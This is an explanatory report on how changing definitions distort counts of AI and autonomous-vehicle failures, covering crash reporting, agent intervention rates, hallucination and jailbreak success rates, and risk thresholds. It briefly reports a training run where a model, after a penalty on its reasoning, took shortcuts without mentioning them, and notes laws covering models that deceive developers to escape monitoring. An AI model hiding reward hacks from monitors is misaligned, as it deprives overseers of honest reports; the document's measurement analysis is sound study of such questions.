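Companies also still report system failures and miles at different levels of detail. They must now give the coordinates of each failure to four decimal places, which locates it to within about 11 metres. They report miles by car and permit type, but not by county or type of road. Researchers will be able to map the failures but still won't be able to calculate a failure rate for city streets.

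### No overlap between the old and new counts

The reporting sections of the California DMV's order do not require companies to file both kinds of report for any period, and they require neither for nearly nine months. The last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, and the DMV removed the old requirement before the next yearly report was due. Reporting of system failures, immobilizations and miles begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which is 26 August 2026 counting from 28 April. The DMV says this delay gives companies time to set up their processes.

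A period of reporting under both definitions would have been more useful here because the DMV's documents leave unclear how closely the measures are related. In December 2025 the DMV relayed the industry's view that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures captured essentially the same scenario, but in its final statement it called system-failure reporting distinct from the old disengagement reporting. A few months of double reporting would have shown similar counts if the industry was right, or how many old disengagements each company no longer has to report if the DMV's later description was right. Companies that kept their test records could still apply both definitions to the same takeovers, but the new rules do not require it.

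## Counting human interventions in the work of AI agents

AI companies have begun to publish the share of tasks that an AI agent finishes without a person stepping in, a figure much like California's disengagement count. OpenAI tracks it for tasks its researchers give to coding agents. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

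The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. An earlier report with the same main title came out on 6 September.

### How OpenAI arrives at the percentage

The September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method. OpenAI starts with sessions in which members of its research organisation use coding agents. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks into bands by the estimated time a human would need, and excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. Its chart of success rates also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so those figures do not continue the September series.

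Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly affect the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as successes and 30 as failures, and leaves the other 40 unclassified. The published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If a better classifier labels more of the uncertain cases the following year, the published rate may change even though the agents perform exactly as before.

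The definition of an intervention also has many borderline cases. A researcher may answer an agent's question, approve a command, supply a file name they forgot to mention, or change their mind about what they want, which is no fault of the agent. Counting only corrections of the agent's mistakes would give a higher share of unassisted work than counting every message after the first.

The count also depends on how closely people supervise the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Someone supervising four agents has less time to correct each one. Interventions could therefore fall even if the agents did not improve, and the unassisted success rate would rise if the classifier missed mistakes that a more attentive supervisor would have fixed.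 eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

The two reports also emphasise different rates. In September, OpenAI included successes with human help in its success rates and reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November figures include only unassisted successes. If agents succeed on 70% of tasks but need help with half of those, the first method gives a success rate of 70% and the second gives 35%. Plotting the two rates on one chart would therefore show a large drop even if the agents' performance had not changed.

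News coverage has also been unclear about whose hours are being counted. Fortune (2026) described the September finding as covering tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI's bands, like METR's horizons, refer to the time a human would need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) correctly refers to human time, but its headline omits that the tasks are ones researchers chose to delegate.

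### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to greater ability. Such a change could have a large effect because success rates vary widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

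Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks a month, all of one of these two kinds, and the agents' success rate on each kind stays the same:

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks | 10 | 40 |
| Coding tasks | 90 | 60 |
| Unassisted successes in monitoring (79%) | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| Unassisted successes in coding (25%) | 22.5 | 15 |
| Overall unassisted rate | 30% | 47% |

The overall rate rises by 16 points before rounding, even though the agents have not improved. The rate can also fall while agents improve, if researchers come to trust them and give them harder work. If monitoring falls from 40 tasks to 10 while the agents get 10 points better at both kinds of work, the overall rate drops from 47% to 40%.

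Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks at OpenAI shifted in a way that would make agents appear to need less human intervention. In January, agents produced mostly research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown notably. But OpenAI measured the mix in tokens, which may not track the number of tasks, and it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work. Sorting tasks by length does not correct for a change in mix, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall into the same band.

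The change in the mix of tasks probably does not explain the whole rise. If there were only these two kinds of work and their success rates stayed fixed, monitoring would have had to grow from zero to 39% of the two-to-four-hour tasks to raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%, and the March figure was below 25%. This calculation is rough because the 79% and 25% success rates cover tasks of all lengths. Monthly success rates for each kind of task would give a much better answer.

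### The "research intern" milestone

In the September report, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It used "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

In the original announcement, in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the goal as an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors by September 2026, followed by a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He did not specify how long a task the system had to complete or how often it had to succeed. The 2026 definition adds a task length and drops the computing scale.

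It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI lowered its standard, because the 2025 definition barely set one. The later definition is more useful but still loose, since "including" tasks of a few days could mean that the system completes most of them or only a handful. The intervention rates published in September only cover tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. They do not contradict the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too, but they do not show how reliably the system handles work that takes several days.

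The next milestone has the same problem. OpenAI describes the 2026 system as an intern and the 2028 one as a researcher, so any claim to have reached the 2028 goal will depend on how much human direction a "researcher" may receive. OpenAI could define that limit now, before it has results that might influence the definition.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the internal figures to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam estimated METR time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon Naam derived from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one for Google. For the original "AI 2027" scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and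 114.

The factors of 33 and 41 come from comparing estimates for the same models. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Using the best model available, instead of the model each company was using, makes the gap about four times as large.

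Google's own conclusions fit a short horizon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that humans remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. But the closeness of the 9- and 12-minute figures means little unless the two companies delegate similar tasks and count interventions in similar ways.

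The gap between the benchmark and internal results for OpenAI's model is 33-fold in hours but much smaller in success rates. Naam's benchmark estimate works out at an 80% chance of success on a task of about 6.6 hours. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks between four and eight hours without help, so the benchmark rate is 2.3 times the internal one at roughly the same task length. The ratio is larger in hours because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks would have to be very short for the internal rate to rise from 35% to 80%.

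METR's logistic curve can convert OpenAI's two published rates into horizons. The conversion below assumes that a typical task in each band lies at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| OpenAI's agents without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
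| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 and would make the gap 24-fold. Both 80% horizons in the table are far shorter than the shortest tasks used in the calculation, so they are extrapolations.

The table also bears on Naam's second claim, that the gap between real work and the benchmarks is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. On this rough curve, the 80% horizon grew by only 30% in the seven months from March, which would mean doubling every 19 months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the 131 days that METR found on its benchmark tasks for models since 2023. Whether the gap is growing may therefore depend on the choice of success rate. The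 curve is fitted to only two points, so there are no other data to test it against, and the change in delegated work affects both horizons.

Kwa and colleagues measured task lengths using skilled people who lacked context specific to the task. OpenAI's phrase, the estimated time "a human would take", doesn't specify whether that human already knows the code. The difference could be large, since METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on issues from their own code than the people METR had recruited. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone experienced with the code, a 12-minute task could take METR's recruits 1 to 3.6 hours. That alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. The gap would not shrink if OpenAI's estimates already assume a newcomer.

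**What counts as success.** In METR's study, software maintainers judged only about half of the AI-written patches that passed automatic tests good enough to merge. Halving an 80% benchmark score would give about 40%, close to the 35% that OpenAI measured. The comparison is loose because METR's patches came from older models and were mostly small. OpenAI's classifier may also accept work that a maintainer would reject, in which case stricter judging would widen the gap again.

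One objection that Naam answers in an addendum is that some tasks may be impossible for any agent to finish without more human input. METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing descriptions, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. Some requests need information that the agent cannot get, and others change halfway through. If 15% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, excluding them would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 33. If 30% were impossible, it would rise to 1 hour 18 minutes, and the gap would fall from 24-fold to fivefold. The share could not be 30% for every kind of work, since agents finished 79% of monitoring tasks unaided.

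The ECI may also not be the ideal measure. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from index scores, well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. A simpler projection starts from METR's corrected 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If that horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached only about 3.5 hours by 1 September. The best models may well have exceeded that trend, but much of the 133-fold gap could be a difference between two extrapolations of benchmark performance.

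Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would affect the 133-fold comparison with the best available model, but not the 33-fold comparison, which uses the same model on both sides. There is little public evidence on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

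These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects would count some of the gap twice. Even so, two or three moderate differences in definition could account for most of the gap. This weakens Naam's claim that the benchmark charts are wrong, since the charts measure something else, but it doesn't weaken the warning against using them to forecast how agents will do in real research.

### Holding the task fixed

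Intervention rates will always depend on both the agent's ability and people's choices about what to delegate and when to step in. An experiment can control what people delegate by giving everyone the same task.

METR had already seen people's choices distort a comparison. Its first study of developer productivity, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR considered the new data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up. It also could not reliably measure the time developers spent on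 each task when they ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had access to AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

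The 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so it is not an estimate of how much AI speeds up research compared with working unaided. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which agents tend to do best. The figure is based on active human time, so a model that works alone for longer stretches could save its user hours of attention without finishing any sooner.

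Repeating the experiment with later models would keep the task and the rule for success the same, whereas a company's intervention rate isn't comparable over time if its researchers keep changing what they delegate. But there is a limit to how fast the script can run. Suppose participants reach that limit after four hours with the older model and after two with the newer one. The older model's result would then be the same at eight hours as at four, so using the eight-hour result as the baseline would suggest a fourfold speed-up when the newer model had only halved the time.

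## What safety reports count as an incident or a failure

Claims that automated systems are getting safer usually rely on a count of failures, such as crashes, security breaches or false statements. Regulators and developers decide what counts as a failure, and they sometimes change the definition. A narrower definition lowers the total, just as a real improvement in safety would.

### The US crash-reporting order

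Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash counts only if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It changed the rules as follows:

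| Crash | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within one day if involved | Within five days if struck |
| Airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away, automated driving system | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away with no other trigger, Level 2 | Within five days | Not reportable |
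| Minor damage, automated driving system | Monthly, for any damage | Monthly, with the limits below |

A minor crash involving an automated driving system is now reportable only if at least one of three conditions is met: the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it. Tow-away reporting changed for Level 2 systems but not for automated driving systems. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, incorrectly describes it as unchanged for both.

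NHTSA set these limits because it uses the reports to find safety defects. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that minor "fender bender" reports were less likely to lead to useful action. The same document says the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, but NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it could make reporting trends hard to compare.

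### What the amendment does to a yearly count

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 90% rise. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule in mid-June 2025, so the 2025 total combines five and a half months under the old rule with six and a half under the new one. The rise would have been larger if NHTSA had kept the old rule.

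Industry estimates cited in the same paper imply that automated vehicles' mileage also grew, from about 26 million miles in the year to June 2024 to 75 million in the following 11 months. If mileage nearly tripled while incidents nearly doubled, incidents per mile fell by about a third. But the mileage periods don't match the calendar years, and some of the fall must come from crashes that companies no longer report.

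The new rule also changes the mix of reported crashes. Suppose robotaxis have 100 minor crashes a year. Other vehicles hit them in 80 and they hit other vehicles in 20, and half of each group causes more than $1,000 of damage. The old rule produces 100 reports. The new one produces 60, which are the 40 costlier crashes in which a robotaxi was hit and all 20 in which it hit another vehicle. Reported crashes fall by 40%, and the share in which the robotaxi hit another vehicle rises from 20% to 33%, although the robotaxis' driving hasn't changed.

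Waymo (2025) responded by ending its comparison of all property-damage and injury crashes with human rates, because no human benchmark has the same uneven threshold. It expects its figures for injuries and airbag deployments to be unaffected, since those crashes must still be reported. Ending the comparison is better than continuing it with a footnote, though readers get less information about minor collisions.

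NHTSA's files contain several reports of some crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined records of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 after removing events such as those on private property or under manual control. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the 736 (about 160) to the police. The 2025 amendment ended most duplicate reporting by different companies, so the number of records could fall sharply in mid-2025 even if crashes stayed level.

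NHTSA also changed its public charts to sort crashes by the system engaged before the crash instead of the system the vehicle was equipped with, according to its web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A crash can therefore move between the two categories without any change in the facts.

**Level 2 systems.** In an Associated Press story carried by Carrier Management (2025), an analyst predicted that the amendment would "significantly reduce" Tesla's reported crashes. NHTSA said that Level 2 tow-aways with no other trigger had made up only 8% of all reported crashes, although the tow-away column in its data was mostly blank. The Associated Press counted 1,040 Level 2 crashes in the 12 months before the announcement. In 2026, NHTSA estimated that it would receive 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it said was consistent with the number received under the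 new rule. Part of the difference may arise because one figure counts crashes and the other counts reports, but growth in the use of these systems could easily outweigh an 8% cut from the change in definition.

A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month. A manufacturer that installs better crash detection may report more crashes the next year and appear to have become less safe. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a general distinction between monitoring incidents, which this reporting system does well, and comparing risks, which also requires data on how much and where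 the vehicles drive.

### Which crashes count as serious

Restricting the count to serious crashes avoids most of the trouble with minor ones, but researchers then have to define "serious". Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, joined the crash files from before and after the amendment and removed duplicates, which left 2,450 incidents. Jang applied several definitions of severity to them. Subtracting the counts for 2021–24 from the totals shows how the share of serious crashes changed:

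| Definition of a serious crash | 2021–24 (828 crashes) | January 2025 to August 2026 (1,622 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, airbag deployment or any tow-away | 29% | 50% |
| Injury, airbag deployment or tow-away of the other vehicle | 14% | 16% |
| Injury or airbag deployment | 12% | 13% |
| Clearly worth reporting to the police | 28% | 15% |

Crashes appear to have become much more serious under the first definition and less serious under the last. Nearly all of the increase in the first row comes from tow-aways of the automated vehicle. Jang explains that operators collect any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, however minor the damage. A robotaxi with a broken sensor may need a tow truck after a bump that a human driver would ignore.

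The fall in the last row is harder to explain, because removing minor crashes from the files should have raised the share worth reporting to the police. Jang had an AI model judge this from the companies' written descriptions, which often omit important facts. Among crashes where the data named a police agency but the description never mentioned the police, the model judged 46% not reportable. The share may have fallen because the descriptions became less informative or because the crashes became milder.

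Injury counts can also be misleading because robotaxis often travel empty. Among 167 of the more serious driverless crashes, Jang found injuries in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi and 44% of those with passengers. A fleet that made more empty trips could therefore report fewer injuries per crash without becoming better at avoiding or softening collisions.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

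Laws on advanced AI models now require similar reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the qualifying events, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

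Because of the injury condition, the theft of a model's weights would not qualify under the weights clause if nobody was hurt. A year with no reported incidents in California could therefore include a major security breach.

New York's RAISE Act first used a broader definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that legislators passed in 2025 covered theft of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of its controls. It did not require an injury, but the event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators then agreed to rewrite much of the law to align it with California's language. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the earlier article.

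According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York gives companies 72 hours to file a report and requires one when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred.

Suppose developers have 10 confirmed incidents in a year and reasonably suspect five more that turn out to be false alarms. If the two states' definitions differ only in that New York also counts suspected incidents, California receives 10 reports and New York receives 15. Adding them gives 25, although only 10 incidents occurred, because each incident is counted twice and each false alarm once. The states' different deadlines can also put the same incident in different years. For an incident on 28 December, New York's report would be due in December and California's in January.

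The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. A national total of state reports would probably jump that year simply because a second state had begun counting. Anyone comparing the two states would need to match individual incidents and separate confirmed incidents from suspected ones.

### Factual errors in OpenAI's system cards

AI developers publish their own safety figures in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's cards have included the rate of factual errors, often called hallucinations. One of its tests, PersonQA, asks questions about people. The error rates for the same models changed from one card to the next:

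| System card | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 30% | 20% | | |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 52% | 20% | 19% | |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | | 16% | | 33% |

GPT-4.5's error rate was 33 points lower than GPT-4o's in the February card, but only 11 points lower than the GPT-4o figure from December. OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4o under that name, so either a change in the model or a change in the test could explain why the two GPT-4o figures differ. The February comparison is safer because both models' figures come from the same round of results.

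OpenAI's o3 made twice as many errors as o1, but it also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said that o3 tended to make more claims overall, both right and wrong. A model can lower this error rate by declining to answer, so the rate alone does not measure knowledge.

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI gave more prominence to a different measure. It used prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, let the models browse the web, and had an AI grader check individual claims. The grader agreed with human assessors about 75% of the time. OpenAI rescored o3 under these conditions, which allows several fair comparisons with the reasoning version of GPT-5:

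| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, with browsing | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Responses with a major error, with browsing | 22% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Errors on the SimpleQA test, without browsing | 46% | 40% | 13% |

All three measures show improvement, but how much depends on whether the model can look things up. Comparing o3's 33% from April with GPT-5's 4.8% from August would instead show a sevenfold improvement, much of it due to new prompts and tools.

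OpenAI changed the prompts again in March 2026. In its GPT-5.4 announcement, it used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, and reported that GPT-5.4's responses were 18% less likely than GPT-5.2's to contain any error. These prompts test known weaknesses, but they may overstate the new model's improvement. If users flagged answers from GPT-5.2, the test selects questions that GPT-5.2 was unusually likely to get wrong, and a model with the same overall accuracy but different weaknesses would do better on them. The 18% also does not continue the trend from the 78% in GPT-5's card, because the 18% concerns any error on flagged prompts, while the 78% concerns major errors on typical prompts.

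Some counts include only the failures that a model discloses. In a training run that Google described in October 2026, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% after a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Developers also test whether people can get a model to do harmful things it is supposed to refuse. They usually report an attack success rate, which is normally the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. Testers may try each request many times.

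Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make such rates comparable. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

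Their main example is a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the one that another model picked as most promising. For the second, they judged a single response. The first rate is in effect a pass@392, so a request with a 1% chance of success per response would count as a success 98% of the time. The first method may still be better, but these two rates cannot show that it is.

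Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to one model 50 times and counted the request as successful if any response was harmful, which gave a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one response each, though it used a different judge. A safety report that switched from one attempt to 50 could make a model look far more dangerous, and switching back would make it look far safer.

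The second condition fails if a test request is labelled harmful but complying with it would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities from one published set against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not violate it. If a developer made its model more willing to answer harmless political questions, a test using these requests would record a decline in safety.

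**The judge.** An automated judge makes mistakes in both directions. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, the reported rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its safe ones, the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Judges' mistakes can differ between models in practice. One study's judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

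Even when a judge's error rates stay the same, the reported success rate can understate progress. Suppose TPR is 90%, FPR is 5%, and a developer cuts the true success rate from 10% to 1%. The reported rate falls from 13.5% to 5.9%, so a tenfold reduction looks only slightly more than twofold. Most of the remaining reported successes are the judge's errors. The developer could correct for this by having people check a sample of the judgements for each model, then solving the equation for α. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method.

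### Whether "not crossed" kept its meaning

Some safety claims reduce test results to a verdict, such as a model not having crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which capabilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The threshold for AI that can improve itself changed considerably:

| Level | December 2023, "model autonomy" | April 2025, "AI self-improvement" |
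|---|---|---|
| High | Can carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Critical | Can survive and replicate on its own, copy itself out past prevailing security, or do AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

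OpenAI said it wanted to focus on risks that met five criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe. It moved self-replication to a separate list of research areas. This made the category's subject clearer, but it also changed what the verdict rules out. A model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems but was poor at research would have crossed the old Critical threshold and might not cross the new one.

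The research part of the Critical threshold also changed in April 2025. OpenAI's 2023 example of fully autonomous research was finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. A model could do that once without meeting the newer criteria of being a superhuman researcher or speeding up progress fivefold for months. A "below Critical" rating from 2024 is therefore a different finding from one made after April 2025.

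OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role in its safeguards. In January 2025 it had rated o3-mini as Medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level. In April it reported only that o3 was below High. That was enough to decide on safeguards, but readers could no longer tell from the ratings whether o3 was closer to the High threshold than o3-mini.

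The fixed comparison with 2024 is an improvement because the threshold will not rise as researchers get used to better tools, but it may become difficult to apply. METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, and each year fewer researchers will be able to show how productive they would be with 2024 tools.

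## Joining an old series to a new one

A publisher that changes a metric can end the old series or try to join it to the new one. Waymo, for example, ended its comparison of all property-damage and injury crashes. Joining two series requires an assumption about how the old and new values relate, and each statistical method relies on a different assumption.

### Overlap runs and the 1994 unemployment survey

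An overlap run, which measures the same things under both definitions, needs the weakest assumptions. It can still go wrong, as the US government found when it redesigned the survey behind the unemployment rate.

That survey covers about 60,000 households a month. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics rewrote the questionnaire and moved it from paper to laptops. Some of the old wording was badly dated. Interviewers had asked anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether they had spent most of the past week "keeping house or something else".

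From July 1992 to December 1993, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households while the main survey continued with the old one. Unemployment was higher in the test survey, so the Bureau expected the redesign to raise the official rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5.

In January 1994 the Bureau switched the main survey to the new questionnaire and used the old one in the smaller survey for five months. The smaller survey still showed higher unemployment than the main one, though it should have shown lower unemployment if the new questionnaire had been the reason for the higher rate.

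Polivka and Miller (1994), in *The CPS After the Redesign*, used the swap to separate two effects. If N is the effect of the new questionnaire and P is the effect of anything else peculiar to the smaller survey, the gap between the surveys was P + N before the swap and P − N after it. They estimated P at 0.41 points and N at 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the gap came from the way the smaller survey was run, although the Bureau had attributed all of it to the questionnaire. One possible reason is that the smaller survey's interviewers had fewer households each, and so more time to pursue those that did not respond at first.

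This result also assumes that each questionnaire had the same effect before and after the swap. If Polivka and Miller had instead assumed that the smaller survey had no effect of its own, they would have had to conclude that the new questionnaire raised measured unemployment by about 0.49 points in 1993 and lowered it by 0.33 points in 1994, which is hard to believe. A separate estimate, based on payroll data and unemployment benefit claims, also put the effect of the change at about 0.08 points.

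The overall effect was small, but the effects on some groups were large. The redesign raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69%. Among the unemployed, it raised the share classed as returning to the job market by 31% and cut the share classed as new to it by 38%. The old questionnaire had counted only full-time work lasting at least two weeks as previous experience, so it classed people who had only worked part time as new. An analyst could therefore join the overall series without adjustment, but not the series for older men.

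AI evaluators have an advantage over the Bureau because they can give the same model both tests. They can also compare results task by task, which removes the noise from differences in task difficulty. When METR compared its old and new testing software, average scores were higher with the old software on 51 tasks and with the new software on 31, although the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks. But an evaluator can still repeat the Bureau's mistake by changing the tasks and the software together and attributing the whole difference to the tasks. METR avoided this for three models by testing every combination of tasks and software.

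### Linking by a ratio

When a model has only an old score, an analyst can convert it to a new one using another model that has both scores. The analyst multiplies the old score by the other model's ratio of new score to old score, assuming that the revision changed both models' scores by the same factor.

Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes on METR's first suite, and METR did not re-estimate it for version 1.1. Five other models from 2025 have published horizons for both versions, and each gives a different conversion:

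| Model used as the link | Old horizon | New horizon | Converted horizon for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 122 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 126 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 134 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 147 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 177 min |

No model is obviously the right one to link the two series through. Opus 4 is the closest relative of Opus 4.1, and linking through it gives 134 minutes. Linking through GPT-5, whose old horizon was the most similar in relative terms, gives 177 minutes. Linking through the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell in the revision, would give only 74 minutes.

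The choice of conversion has a large effect on short-run trends. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 111 days after Opus 4.1. The doubling time between those releases was 130 days if Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 177 minutes, and 80 days if it had a horizon of 122 minutes. The two conversions differ by about half a doubling, which would change the doubling time since GPT-4 by only about 8%.

A ratio link uses old tasks to measure growth up to the linking model and new tasks to measure growth after it. With GPT-5 as the link, growth from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 comes from the old suite and growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 from the new one. Noise in either GPT-5 measurement directly affects the result, and METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

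Using several links reduces this noise. The geometric mean of the five conversions is 140 minutes. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons instead allows for the revision affecting strong and weak models differently. A line fitted to these five models and the two versions of GPT-4 gives 136 minutes. But individual models are typically about 30% off that line, so a converted value should have a wider margin of error than a measured one.

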